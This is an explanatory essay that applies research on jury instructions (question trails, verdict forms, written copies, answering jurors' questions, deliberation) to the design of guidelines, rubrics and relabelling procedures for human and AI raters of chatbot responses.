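In *Using a flow-chart to improve comprehension of jury instructions*, Semmler and Brewer (2002) had 234 mock jurors listen to a case summary and instructions on self-defence in one of eight formats. People who also had a flow chart described the elements of self-defence 28% better than people without instructions, and 11% better than people who only heard the instructions. But Comiskey reports that the format made no significant difference when everyone applied the law to four new stories.

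Brewer, Harvey and Semmler (2004), in *Improving comprehension of jury instructions with audio‐visual presentation*, combined a flow chart with computer animations in which crash-test dummies acted out the law. Comprehension among ordinary citizens rose by 40%, enough to close the gap with law students, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the flow chart.

A much-cited English study, Thomas (2010), has a similar problem. It tested 797 jurors, and Comiskey reports that only 31% of those who just heard the directions on self-defence fully understood them, compared with 48% of those who also got a written summary. The test only asked jurors to identify the two questions the judge had told them to consider, so having the text may have been enough, whether or not it was set out in steps.

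The best test of the steps themselves is *Asking the Right Questions*, by Spivak, Ogloff and Clough (2019). It compared standard instructions with three alternatives (plain language, a checklist and fact-based questions) among 1,007 Australians called for jury service. Before deliberating, all three alternative groups paraphrased the law better than the standard group. The group with fact-based questions also did better than every other group on true/false questions about applying the law, but not on multiple-choice ones. After deliberation, it did better on multiple-choice questions too. Spivak (2017), in a thesis on the same experiment, cautions that only a limited number of people took the test after deliberation, because it was given only when time remained.

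This result is encouraging for people who write rater guidelines. Plain language alone helped people explain the law, but fact-based questions helped them further on one of the tests of applying it.

Real jurors showed the same pattern. In *The Impact of Fact‐Based Instructions on Juror Application of the Law* (2020), Spivak, Ogloff and colleagues compared 287 New Zealand jurors given fact-based instructions with 176 Australian jurors given standard ones. The New Zealand jurors were significantly better at applying the law to new situations, but no better at recalling or recognising it. The researchers controlled for education, trial length and other factors, though the two countries may differ in other ways.

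It is less clear whether the verdicts improved. Trood, Spivak and Ogloff compared how often the judge agreed with the jury's verdict in 45 New Zealand and 41 Australian trials, and found that fact-based instructions made no difference to the rate of agreement. Jurors who received these instructions did rate their own understanding higher, and higher ratings were associated with more agreement between judge and jury.

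#### Where the lists failed

Comiskey describes an experiment by Ogloff (1998) in which 545 Canadians watched a filmed trial for attempted murder and assault. A decision tree didn't improve their comprehension. Ogloff watched the recordings of the deliberations and found that the jurors hadn't used it.

Other lists failed for different reasons. Wiener and colleagues tested death penalty instructions on 665 people in 2004. A decision tree raised accuracy by 6%, which was not significant, while simplified instructions raised it by 15%, which was significant. But people who got the tree got no other instructions, so nobody had explained to them the law it outlined. In another 2004 study, on DNA evidence, mock jurors who used a decision tree scored no better than those without any aid, though 69% found it at least somewhat helpful.

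The law may also have been too simple for a list to help. Essex and Goodman-Delahunty (2014) found no benefit in a trial with one charge, where the test covered only reasonable doubt. In an earlier study, which used the case of a mother accused of killing one of her triplets, jurors with a question trail did best on complex legal questions, while those with ordinary written instructions did best on simple ones. *Effectiveness of Question Trails as Jury Decision Aids* (McKay, Nolan and Smithson) tested 92 people individually and found only limited evidence of a benefit.

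A list can also make an easy decision harder. In *Singh v R* (2014), a New Zealand Court of Appeal case, convicted defendants argued that judges had used long, complicated question trails in trials that depended on a single issue. The invented rule has only three parts, so twelve questions would probably hinder raters more than help them, especially since extra material can obscure the main principle.

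### Can a list push people towards an answer?

American judges have worried that breaking a verdict into steps can push jurors towards finding a defendant guilty. In 1968 the paediatrician Benjamin Spock and other opponents of the Vietnam War stood trial for conspiring to help men avoid the draft, and the judge gave the jury ten written questions. The appeal court's chief judge objected that going step by step was the easiest way to get a jury to convict, "and perhaps force" it to. A juror who wanted to acquit might not find any single question to answer with a no. One juror reportedly told Spock afterwards, "We had no choice. He did what the government said he did."

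Comiskey considers the fear alarmist, partly because the questions in Spock's case described ten versions of the same wrongdoing instead of breaking the offence into its elements. Comiskey would also tell jurors that they needn't use the list. That answer works less well for raters, who may ignore an optional list, as Ogloff's jurors did.

Newer experiments suggest that the format can change the outcome, though not in the direction the court feared. Burd and colleagues asked 267 mock jurors to decide a defamation case. Those who gave a general verdict found for the plaintiff more often than those who filled in a special verdict form. A second experiment had the same result. In it, 292 people deliberated in groups, and those with the special form also had to give reasons. In criminal cases, Sood found that people who followed a sequence of questions acquitted more often, although they understood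 the law no better. Wiggins and Breckler, however, found that a special verdict form did not change decisions on liability but increased the damages.

The way the answers combine into a decision may explain some of this. A plaintiff or prosecutor usually has to prove every element, so each additional question gives a juror another chance to say no. With a list of faults, a single yes is enough to reject the response, so each additional question gives a rater another chance to reject it. Suppose a list has five possible faults, and a rater wrongly ticks each one 4% of the time. If the errors are independent, 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, of faultless responses will get at least one tick. A developer who adds questions about faults should therefore expect more rejections, including more mistaken ones.

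### Asking for facts or for a judgment

Fact-based questions can also change the standard people apply. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) had people label online comments and pictures of clothes, meals and dogs. One group knew the relevant rule, such as a ban on aggressive dogs in a block of flats, and judged whether each item broke it. Another group did not know the rule and answered only factual questions, such as whether the dog looked aggressive. The researchers then used those answers to determine whether the item broke the rule.

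The factual answers produced more violations. The gap ranged from about 8% for clothes to 20% for dogs, and models trained on the factual labels also predicted more violations. The researchers didn't test why, but they suggest that people are more lenient when they know they are deciding whether someone broke a rule. For example, a person asked whether a dog breaks the rule, rather than whether it looks aggressive, may think about the owner who would have to give it up.

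New Zealand jurors fall between these two groups because they answer questions about facts but know that a yes can lead to a conviction. Raters could be in any of the three positions, depending on how the developer writes the question. They will probably say yes more often to "Does the response contain a factual mistake?" than to "Does it contain a mistake serious enough to reject it?" The first question suits a fixed rule that the developer wants everyone to apply strictly, while the second suits a standard such as "materially", where the developer wants raters to excuse a minor mistake such as a wrong publication year. If the developer treats answers to the first question as answers to the second, the AI will learn a stricter policy than the developer intended.

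### From one overall choice to a rubric

Early preference data mostly recorded one overall choice per pair of responses. In 2022 DeepMind collected more detailed judgments for its chatbot Sparrow, which Glaese, McAleese and colleagues describe in *Improving Alignment of Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements*. They wrote 23 rules, such as one against pretending to be human. Raters still chose between responses, but in other conversations they tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. The researchers trained one kind of reward model on the preferences and another on the rule judgments. When people tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time.

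By 2025 developers were also writing criteria for individual prompts. For OpenAI's *HealthBench*, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. Each criterion carries points, which can be negative, and an AI model marks whether a response meets it. A list of separately marked criteria like this is called a rubric. A rubric for a single prompt resembles a New Zealand question trail, because an expert has already translated the general standard into facts to look for. For example, "Is it materially accurate?" becomes "Does it give the correct maximum dose?" But someone has to write a new rubric for every prompt. The 2026 searcher-preferences project described earlier takes less work, because raters check every response against the same few constraints before comparing responses.

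No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned preference raters to either make an overall choice or use a rubric for the same rule, then checked their answers against known ones. The hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues tested detailed criteria, but not as a sequence of steps. It is therefore plausible that rubrics help human raters, but most of the evidence comes from research on jurors.

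#### What a total score can hide

Adding up points can build Ana's mistake into the scoring. Suppose a rubric for the painkiller question gives 5 points for the correct maximum dose, 4 for explaining the side effects, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for clear writing. A lively answer that meets every criterion except the dose gets 9 points, while a dull answer with only the correct dose gets 5. To make the dose decisive, the developer would have to give it more than 9 points, the total for everything else. It is simpler to require the correct dose before anyone counts points.

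Combining answers from several raters causes a different problem, which legal theorists call the doctrinal paradox. Suppose response A is more helpful than response B, and three raters check whether A is materially less safe or less accurate than B.

| | Less safe? | Less accurate? | Choice under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | No | B |
| Rater 2 | No | Yes | B |
| Rater 3 | No | No | A |
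| Majority | No | No | B |

Two of the three raters would reject A, but a majority finds nothing wrong with its safety, and a majority finds nothing wrong with its accuracy. Software that takes the majority answer to each question would choose A. The developer has to decide whether to combine the raters' answers to each question or their final choices. If the risk is serious, the developer should probably have an expert review A instead.

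A rubric also omits whatever its writer didn't think of, and an answer can meet every criterion and still be confusing as a whole. Burd and colleagues point to a related worry about special verdicts, because jurors naturally fit evidence into a story and, in earlier experiments, made weaker and less confident decisions when they received the evidence item by item. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a rubric to train AI models. In one, an AI judge marked each item and software added up the points. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, which generally worked better. Although this result is about AI judges, it is a reason to keep an overall question for human raters as well.

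### Ratings, rankings and lists of options

A developer can ask raters to score each response separately or to compare two responses directly. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgment on the same responses. They converted the scores into preferences, so that a response scored 5 beat one scored 4, and checked whether the direct comparisons gave the same result.

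| 500 comparisons by people | Share |
|---|---|
| Scores and direct comparison gave the same result | 40.6% |
| One gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| They gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues stress that the two methods disagreed on about 60% of pairs. Most of those disagreements involved a tie, which is less serious than a reversed preference, but agreement was still poor. Given how often each method produced ties, the two would have agreed on about 33% of pairs by chance, so kappa is only 0.11. Ordinary disagreement between people must account for some of this, since a fourth annotator matched the majority of three others on only 62.7% of direct comparisons, even with half credit for some ties.

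People also seemed to value different things in the two tasks. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one, while those who scored them separately marked it down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

The choice of format also affected which trained model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its direct comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses directly with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained model's picks won 39.2%. When people scored responses separately, the two did about equally well. These models were weak by today's standards, but a developer could still easily make the mistake of testing a model only in the format it was trained on.

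The invented rule depends on whether one response is less safe or accurate than the other, so comparing the two directly suits it better than scoring each separately. With separate scores, two responses that both get a 5 for accuracy would tie, even if one has the wrong dose. But separate scores do reveal pairs in which both responses are bad.

The options on the form matter too. Yung and Demberg (2024), in *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation*, studied how people label the link between two sentences, such as cause or contrast. In an earlier project, workers had typed any connecting word that fitted and then, if necessary, narrowed down its meaning. Yung and Demberg had workers label the same set of about 6,500 items by choosing from 28 connecting words instead.

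| | Typed their own word | Chose from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of workers who gave the most common label | 51% | 40% |
| Different labels per item | 4.3 | 6.3 |

Workers who typed their answers agreed more, but largely because they kept using a few common words. The list reminded workers of rarer possibilities, many of them valid. Raters may well behave similarly. An open question such as "Is anything wrong with this response?" may mostly turn up obvious errors, while a list that includes "outdated advice" might remind raters to look for it. They could then agree less even though they were checking more carefully. The options should still include "neither" and "can't tell".

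### When an AI model reads the steps

Many guidelines now have AI readers as well as human ones. The best evidence on steps for AI readers comes from *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which started with guidelines that human annotators had used to score stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot responses. An AI model scored each item up to 16 times while writing out its reasoning, and the researchers kept the first attempt that matched the human score. Another model then turned the reasoning from those attempts into a step-by-step procedure and a more detailed description of each score.

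Four leading models of 2025 scored new items with the old and new guidelines. Of the two sets of new guidelines, the table includes only the better one. Kendall's tau measures agreement with people. It is 1 if two raters put all the items in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. An intraclass correlation measures agreement between the models, and 1 is again perfect agreement.

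| | Original guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, average of all tasks | 0.316 | 0.361 |
| Agreement with people, helpfulness of chatbot responses | 0.366 | 0.390 |
| Agreement between models, average of all tasks | 0.580 | 0.621 |
| Agreement between models, how engaging a story is | 0.883 | 0.810 |

In one example, people had given a story 2 out of 5 for complexity. Claude gave it 1 because it lacked structure, and DeepSeek gave it 3 because its surreal details seemed complex. With the new guidelines, both models first listed the story's elements, then assessed how well it developed them, and gave it a 2.

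The gains are modest, and they can't all be credited to the steps, because the new guidelines also included information about how people had scored earlier items. The researchers tested the steps and the new score descriptions separately on three tasks. The steps alone helped more for the correctness of chatbot responses (0.354 to 0.374, against 0.359 for the score descriptions alone). The score descriptions helped more for news summaries, where the steps had almost no effect. This suggests that a drafter should first find out whether readers lack a procedure to follow or a definition of the scores.

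It is also doubtful that the procedure reflects how people reasoned, because a matching score is weak evidence of matching reasons. On a five-point scale, a model that guesses at random has a 97% chance of matching the human score at least once in 16 attempts.

The models agreed less about story engagement after the change. The researchers suggest that the old guidelines may have produced a shared bias that the new ones removed. That's possible, but agreement alone can't confirm it, whether the raters are AI models or people.

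Some procedures that would exhaust a person are practical with AI readers. A developer can put each question to the model in a fresh conversation, so that its answer on helpfulness can't influence its answer on safety. The developer can also show each pair in both orders, as Bansal and colleagues did, and record a tie if the model's choice changes. The Cisco team found that models can apply a rule document of several hundred lines fairly consistently, so a rubric that works for them may be far too long for people. Zhang, Gao and colleagues think their guidelines might help human raters too, but they didn't test this.

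### The invented rule as a list of questions

As a list in the style of a question trail, the rewritten version of the invented rule might look like this:

> 1. Is one response clearly more likely than the other to get someone hurt? If yes, choose the other response and stop.
> 2. Does only one response make a mistake that could change what the user does? If yes, choose the other response and stop.
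> 3. Choose the more helpful response.

Suppose a user asks how to appeal against a parking fine. Response A explains the possible grounds and drafts a good letter, but says the deadline is 28 days away when it is 14. Response B is a dull paragraph with the right deadline. Neither response would hurt anyone, so the rater moves on to the second question, finds that A's deadline is wrong and chooses B. With these steps, Ana would not have to weigh A's good letter against its wrong deadline.

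Suppose another user asks how to strip and repaint an old window frame. Response A gives correct instructions for sanding it but doesn't mention that old paint may contain lead. Response B warns about the lead but recommends the wrong primer, so the new paint will peel. A is less safe, B is less accurate, and the rater finds A more helpful.

| Order of the questions | Parking fine | Window frame |
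|---|---|---|
| Safety, accuracy, helpfulness | B | B |
| Accuracy, safety, helpfulness | B | A |
| Helpfulness first, then stop | A | A |

The order of the first two questions makes no difference to the parking fine, but it decides the result for the window frame. By putting safety first, the drafter has decided that safety outranks accuracy, perhaps without noticing. The rewritten rule had a different policy, which was to send pairs like this one for review. To keep that policy, the list has to collect both answers before anyone stops:

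> Answer both questions for each response before you choose.
>
> 1. Is it clearly more likely than the other to get someone hurt?
> 2. Does it make a mistake that the other does not make and that could change what the user does?
>
> If you answered yes for only one response, choose the other one. If you answered yes for both, mark the pair for review. If you answered no for both, choose the more helpful response. If you can't tell, even after checking the facts, mark the pair for an expert.

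The last sentence deals with doubt, which the law already settles for a question trail. A juror who isn't sure that Mr Smith used the glass as a weapon has to answer no, because the prosecution must prove its case. The invented rule doesn't cover doubt, so a rater who doesn't know the right dose could reasonably answer either way.

Helpfulness also comes last because an early preference can bias later judgments. Burd and colleagues cite research in which people who already favoured one side interpreted new evidence to fit that preference. In another experiment, giving reasons before a judgment reduced the influence of emotion on mock judges, but giving them afterwards did not. A rater who has already picked the lively answer may similarly be too quick to decide that its mistake is harmless.

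The form should show the questions one at a time, so that raters can't overlook the list as Ogloff's jurors did. Each question should have its definitions and decided cases directly below it. For a batch of poems about goldfish, the developer could drop the safety question, much as a New Zealand judge drops a point nobody disputes.

A rater's answers to the questions also make mistakes easier to diagnose. If a rater answers no to the second question and then chooses the response with the wrong deadline, they probably missed the error or thought it was harmless. If they answer yes and choose it anyway, they misunderstood the list or rejected the rule. On a small sample, the developer could ask raters which response they would choose without the list. If careful raters keep preferring a different response from the one their answers lead to, the list may be missing a question.

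## Giving the instructions, answering questions and allowing discussion

Raters will eventually see a pair of responses that their list of questions doesn't cover. For example, the livelier response might give advice that was correct until last year. The list asks whether a response makes a mistake that could change what the user does, but it doesn't mention outdated advice. The rater can guess, ask another rater or ask the developer. Jurors have similar choices, and their experience shows how much it matters when they get the instructions, whether they can keep the text, and how the judge answers their questions.

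### Instructions before and after the evidence

Jurors who hear the law only at the end of a trial have to follow the evidence without knowing which facts matter. The Scottish Government's research review *Methods of conveying information to jurors* (2018) describes several experiments in which jurors received the instructions earlier.

Vicki Smith, who also ran the burglary and kidnapping experiments, showed 125 people a two-and-a-half-hour video of a homicide trial. Each person heard the instructions before the evidence, after it, both times or not at all. Scores were low in every group, but people who heard the instructions both times understood the law better than people who heard them only afterwards. Hearing them only beforehand had no effect.

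Early instruction didn't help Smith's participants remember the evidence, but it did help in ForsterLee and Horowitz's experiment, in which 120 people watched a civil trial. It also made people better at telling plaintiffs with strong claims from those with weak ones, especially if they took notes. But people who got the instructions late had to listen to them between the evidence and the memory test, which may explain part of the difference in memory. Bourgeois and colleagues, who used an audio recording of a trial, found that early instruction didn't help people tell the claims apart.

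When Smith asked people halfway through the trial, those who had already heard the instructions were more likely to be undecided. This is evidence against the worry that jurors who learn the law early will also make up their minds early.

Evidence from real trials is mixed. In *Instructing Jurors*, Heuer and Penrod (1989) randomly assigned early instructions to some of 67 Wisconsin trials and collected questionnaires from 550 jurors. Early instructions helped jurors follow legal guidelines when deciding, but didn't reduce their confusion or help them remember what the judge said. Jurors could take the questionnaire home and returned it about two days later on average, so the study may have missed some benefits.

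Raters already read their guidelines before they see any responses, but Smith's participants needed the instructions twice. If a developer explains the rule in a training session and then gives raters a form with two buttons, the raters get the instructions only beforehand, which had no effect in Smith's experiment. The developer could easily repeat the relevant clause on the form. Raters may need the reminder less than jurors do, though, because a comparison takes minutes and a trial takes hours or days.

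### A copy for every juror

According to a 1979 survey cited by Severance and Loftus, seven US states prohibited written copies of the instructions in criminal trials, while twelve required them. One argument against copies was that jurors who read well would gain too much influence. A single shared copy may make that imbalance worse, since whoever holds it can dominate the discussion. Yet in a later survey cited by Diamond and colleagues, every juror got a copy in only about a third of state trials.

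The Arizona jurors all had copies of the instructions and used them. In nearly half the trials, at least half of the jurors read an instruction aloud. One jury had to decide whether a man who repaired a furnace had negligently caused a fire. Two jurors thought he couldn't have been negligent because he hadn't meant to cause it. A third pointed out that the instruction didn't mention intention, and one of the two then read out the definition, "Negligence is the failure to use reasonable care."

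Written copies can settle what the instructions say, but they don't necessarily make the meaning clear. In the Wisconsin trials, Heuer and Penrod found that copies seemed to reduce disputes about the instructions without helping jurors recall them. Randall's online workers did benefit from reading the instructions while listening to them, but a written copy can't clarify a term that the drafter didn't define.

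### When jurors ask the judge

Severance and Loftus collected the questions that juries sent to 19 judges in and around Seattle over one year. In 99 of the judges' 405 jury trials (24%), the jury sent at least one written question. These jurors had copies of their instructions, so their questions about the law probably came from confusion more than forgetfulness.

One jury wrote that it was split 11 to 1 because "one person feels they need a better definition of intent." The judge told the jurors to read the instructions again. Another jury asked for a definition of "dominion and control" and learned that it would get no additional instructions. A few judges did give real answers. When a jury asked what "on or about" meant, the judge said that in this case it meant June 7, 1979. Severance and colleagues therefore overstated slightly when they later wrote that the judges "invariably" refused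 to explain a problematic instruction in other words.

Judges are cautious about giving jurors a new explanation because it can become grounds for an appeal. But in 1946 the US Supreme Court told judges, in *Bollenbach v. United States*, to clear up a jury's difficulties "with concrete accuracy". Sending jurors back to a sentence they didn't understand does not meet that standard.

In one of the recorded Arizona cases, this kind of reply led jurors to award too much. The list of damages included "Reasonable expenses of necessary medical care, treatment, and services rendered". The drafters meant medical services, but the jurors thought "services rendered" covered the plaintiff's lawyer. They asked the judge, who told them to look at the page on damages. They had already been studying that page, so they took the reply to mean that they should estimate the lawyer's fees, and they added a third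 to the award. Diamond and colleagues counted 176 mistaken comments about this phrase, and nobody corrected any of them. The judge could have prevented the extra award by replying, "Services means medical services. Do not add lawyers' fees."

#### Questions before deliberation

Diamond and colleagues end their article by proposing a reform that would make it easier for jurors to ask questions. Arizona jurors could ask about their final instructions only after they began deliberating. They had to agree on a question, write it down, have the foreperson sign it and call the bailiff. The judge then had to find the lawyers. Juries waited 19 minutes on average for a reply, and one waited 49 minutes.

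Under the proposal, the judge would read the instructions in court while each juror followed on a copy, then immediately take written questions from the jurors. The lawyers would still be there, so the judge could consult them before answering. Judges might worry that a wrong answer would lead to an appeal, but without the questions, jurors would start deliberating with their misunderstandings uncorrected. Diamond and colleagues call this step radical, although teachers do something similar every day. No judge in their study tried it, so we can't tell from the recordings how well it would work.

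Allowing people to ask questions may not be enough to get them to ask. In a study of real jurors by Matthews and colleagues, which the Scottish Government's review describes, 67% had wanted to ask something about the evidence during the trial, but only half of those felt able to. Some thought it wasn't their place. Getting answers doesn't always improve understanding, either. Dann and colleagues let 20 mock juries question expert witnesses about DNA evidence, and 14 of them did. These jurors also took notes, but they understood the evidence no better than jurors who could do neither.

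### When discussion corrects mistakes

Jurors did most of the correcting in the Arizona deliberations. They corrected 32.3% of the comprehension errors without the judge, the judge alone corrected 9.2%, and the jurors and judge together corrected another 5.2%, for a total of 46.7%. Some kinds of error were much easier to correct than others.

| Kind of error | Errors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Language, ordinary words | 268 | 75.4% |
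| Language, technical terms | 333 | 27.9% |
| Structural, fitting together claims, liability and damages | 160 | 26.9% |
| Structural, other | 174 | 60.9% |
| Omission | 1,234 | 46.0% |

A juror can correct a mistake about an ordinary word by pointing to the written instructions. In the case about the defective product, another juror eventually said, "I think the 'and' is important there," and the rest agreed. Written instructions are less helpful with technical terms they don't define.

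However, the gap in correction rates between ordinary and technical language is smaller than it looks. Excluding the 176 errors about "services rendered" raises the correction rate for technical terms from 27.9% to 59.2%, and the overall rate to about 51%.

Several mock-jury studies found that deliberation helped much less. In 2004 Wiener and colleagues found that it had essentially no effect on how well people understood death penalty instructions. In a 2009 study by Lynch and Haney, mock jurors still scored below 50% after deliberating on a death penalty case. The Scottish Government review concludes that deliberation helps jurors remember evidence more than it helps them understand the law.

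Written copies and simpler cases may explain part of the difference, as they may for the Arizona jurors' accuracy in general. Jurors in some of the studies that found no benefit had no written instructions to point to, and a group can't correct an error if nobody in it knows the right answer. The studies also measured different things. In Arizona, an error counted as corrected when someone gave the right meaning, even if the person who made the error wasn't convinced, whereas a test after deliberation measures what each person ended up believing.

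A simple model shows how much the text could matter. Suppose five people discuss a rule that has one correct reading, and whether each person first read it correctly is independent of whether the others did. If a single correct reader can convince the group by pointing to the text, the group nearly always gets it right. If the group adopts the majority's reading, it gets the rule wrong whenever most members misread it, as it would with majority voting.

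| Share of people who read the rule correctly | Group is right if one correct reader is enough | Group is right if the majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 70% | Over 99% | 84% |

Real groups are probably somewhere in between. A developer can move them towards the middle column by making sure the text answers the question they are discussing.

### What a developer can offer raters

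Each of these court practices has a counterpart in a rating project.

| In court | For raters |
|---|---|
| Instructions before and after the evidence | Practice pairs before the work starts, and the relevant clause beside each question |
| Written questions before deliberation | A round of questions after practice, before any labels count |
| The judge's answer to a jury | A dated ruling that every rater can see |
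| Deliberation | Group review of hard pairs, after each rater has recorded a choice |

Practice pairs should come with explained answers. For the letter about the parking fine, the explanation might read, "Choose B. A gives the deadline as 28 days when it is 14, so the user could miss it. A's letter is better, but that does not make up for the error." Some pairs should contain only a trivial error, as in the trial of two guidelines.

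Raters also need somewhere to send questions. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Nuance*, compared practices in 101 papers on subjective labelling with the way social scientists code interviews and other texts. Social scientists revise their categories as they work, but labelling projects rarely do. A labeller with a doubt may only be able to mark the item "unsure" or "neutral". Wan and colleagues recommend pilots, written reasons, categories that can change, and rewards for labellers who explain their interpretations. Rewards matter for questions too, because a rater paid by the item loses money by stopping to write one.

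Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a guide from a company that supplies raters, suggests keeping questions and their outcomes in a shared spreadsheet, because new people find it hard to catch up from a chat channel. It also recommends numbering each version of the guidelines and recording which version the rater used for each label. This is a vendor's practical advice, not an experimental result, but it would be hard to correct old labels without those records.

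#### Evidence from labelling projects

In one of the 2026 labelling projects described earlier, two students misread "neutral" in restaurant reviews despite a training video. One practice sentence with an explained answer might have helped them. In another, ToxiREX, annotators caught some of their own errors by reviewing disagreements. Neither project had a comparison group to isolate the effect of training or review.

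Lee and colleagues' experiment on six annotation guidelines gives more reason to doubt the value of discussion. Two pairs of researchers reached agreement by talking, but that agreement didn't carry over to outsiders who used their guidelines. Written rulings have better support, from Pradhan and colleagues' comparison of image-labelling instructions with and without decided cases.

A developer could test training directly on preference raters by dividing them into three groups. The first would get only the guideline, the second would also get practice pairs with the correct choices, and the third would get all of this plus explanations of the choices. All three groups would then judge new critical pairs. If the third group did no better than the second, the drafter could stop writing explanations.

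### How these measures can fail

Discussion can make people more confident without making them better informed. In Severance and Loftus's first experiment with students, those who got no instructions were more certain of their verdicts if they had deliberated, even though deliberating gave them no access to the law.

Suppose Ana, Dan and Carla review a pair of answers together, and only Carla has understood the rule correctly. If she gives in to the others, the developer gets three matching labels, all of them wrong. Each rater should therefore record a choice and a reason before the discussion, and the developer should keep that first choice. Anyone who wants to change another rater's mind should point to the clause that supports their view. If no clause settles the matter, the group should send a question to the developer instead of voting.

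Matching labels after a discussion also contain less information than they seem to. If the choices of five raters have a correlation of 0.8, they are worth about as much as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or 1.2, independent choices. Raters shouldn't discuss clauses marked as the rater's own preference before they choose, because there is no misreading to correct.

#### Too many rulings

Three rulings a day add up to 90 in six weeks. A rater who joins in the last week may never read them all, and some will contradict others. The Arizona data suggest that length isn't harmful in itself. Juries with longer instructions made more errors, but they also talked more about the law, and the share of their comments that were wrong was not significantly higher. Those instructions ran to 33 pages at most, though, and jurors had time to read them together, which raters with a ten-minute limit don't have.

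Someone should therefore go through the log every week. If several rulings follow from one principle, the drafter can put the principle in the guideline and remove the rulings from the raters' page. The drafter can archive a ruling about one strange pair. Raters should see a short list of current rulings beside the clause they explain, while drafters keep access to the full log.

#### Too little time

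Clear guidelines don't help raters who can't afford to follow them. Suppose the developer pays $2 per pair, and a rater can read both responses and choose in four minutes. That comes to $30 an hour. If checking the facts takes another four minutes, a careful rater earns $15 an hour. The developer is telling raters to check facts but paying them more per hour if they don't.

Tiredness may also change what raters choose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that raters may move between preference work and distressing safety work for the same vendor, and carry strain from one to the other. They add that researchers usually can't get data on raters' time on task, breaks or workload. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, so nobody outside the companies can easily tell how much strain affects preference comparisons.

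A developer can check whether its raters tire by placing pairs with known answers at random points in each shift. To detect a fall from 80% correct in the first hour to 70% in the last, it would need about 290 independent answers from each hour. If accuracy falls, raters need shorter shifts or more breaks, and rewriting the rule would waste time. If accuracy is as low in the first hour as in the last, tiredness from the shift probably isn't the main problem.

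### One question, from query to revised clause

Suppose a user asks how much they can pay into a tax-free savings account this year. Response A explains the account well but gives last year's limit, which was higher. Response B gives the correct limit in one dull sentence. A rater called Farid asks the developer, "A's limit was right until April. Does old information count as a mistake?"

A reply such as "Please reread question 2" would repeat the judge's mistake in the "services rendered" case. The developer first needs to find out whether Farid missed something or the guideline has a gap. The developer shows the pair to ten other raters without mentioning Farid's query, and six choose A. Their reasons show that they noticed the old limit but disagreed about whether it counted, so the guideline has a gap.

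The policy owner could tell raters to judge facts as of the day of rating, the day the user asked, or the last day covered by the AI's training data. If raters used the last day of the training data, they would excuse the AI for not knowing about the change, but the user would still pay in too much. If they used the day of rating, they would penalise an answer that was right when the user read it. The policy owner picks the day the user asked, and the developer adds that date to the form because raters can't apply the ruling without it.

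Farid gets an answer the same day: "Yes. Choose B, because a user who followed A would pay in too much." The ruling goes in the log for everyone else.

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Date and version | 9 March, version 1.2 |
| Question | Does information that used to be correct count as a mistake? |
| Ruling | Yes, if it was already out of date when the user asked and could change what the user does |
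| Reason | The user may act on it |
| Does not cover | Facts that changed after the user asked |
| What happened next | Added to question 2 in version 1.3 |

The revised clause reads:

> 2. Does it make a mistake that the other does not make and that could change what the user does? Judge facts as they stood on the date the user asked. Information that was already out of date on that date counts as a mistake.

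Before releasing the clause, the drafter tries it on a few similar pairs. In one, the limit changed the day after the user asked. In another, the user wants to know the limit for 2019. In a third, a response uses the tax office's old name, which wouldn't affect what the user does. Raters who have learned only that old information is bad will get these pairs wrong.

#### Labels from before the change

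The developer has labels for 12,000 pairs, one per pair, all made under version 1.2. Discarding them all would be wasteful, because the new clause affects few of them. A search for prices, limits, deadlines and similar details finds 600 pairs. Two checkers review these and find 150 in which only one response was out of date in a way that mattered. Raters chose the outdated response in 90 of the 150, or 60%, which would train a reward model to score such responses about 0.41 higher than the up-to-date ones.

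It is better to have new raters judge all 150 pairs under version 1.3, without seeing the old labels, than to reverse those 90 labels. In some pairs the up-to-date response may be less safe, and the guideline sends such pairs for review. Suppose 80% of new choices favour the up-to-date response. If the developer replaced only the 90 labels it disliked, the final share would be 88%, because it would have kept the 60 labels that already favoured that response and rechecked only the others. Replacing all 150 gives 80%, and a lead of 1.39 for the up-to-date response.

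The search may also have missed some pairs. If a checker looks at a random 300 of the other 11,400 pairs and finds none affected, up to about 1% of the 11,400 (114 pairs) could still be affected. The developer might accept that for savings limits, but for drug doses it should probably search again.

The old labels should stay on file with their version number, but they shouldn't count against the raters who made them. Mercor warns that a developer who loses track of versions can penalise people for choices that weren't mistakes at the time. Version 1.2 didn't cover Farid's question, so the raters who chose the old limit hadn't broken any rule.
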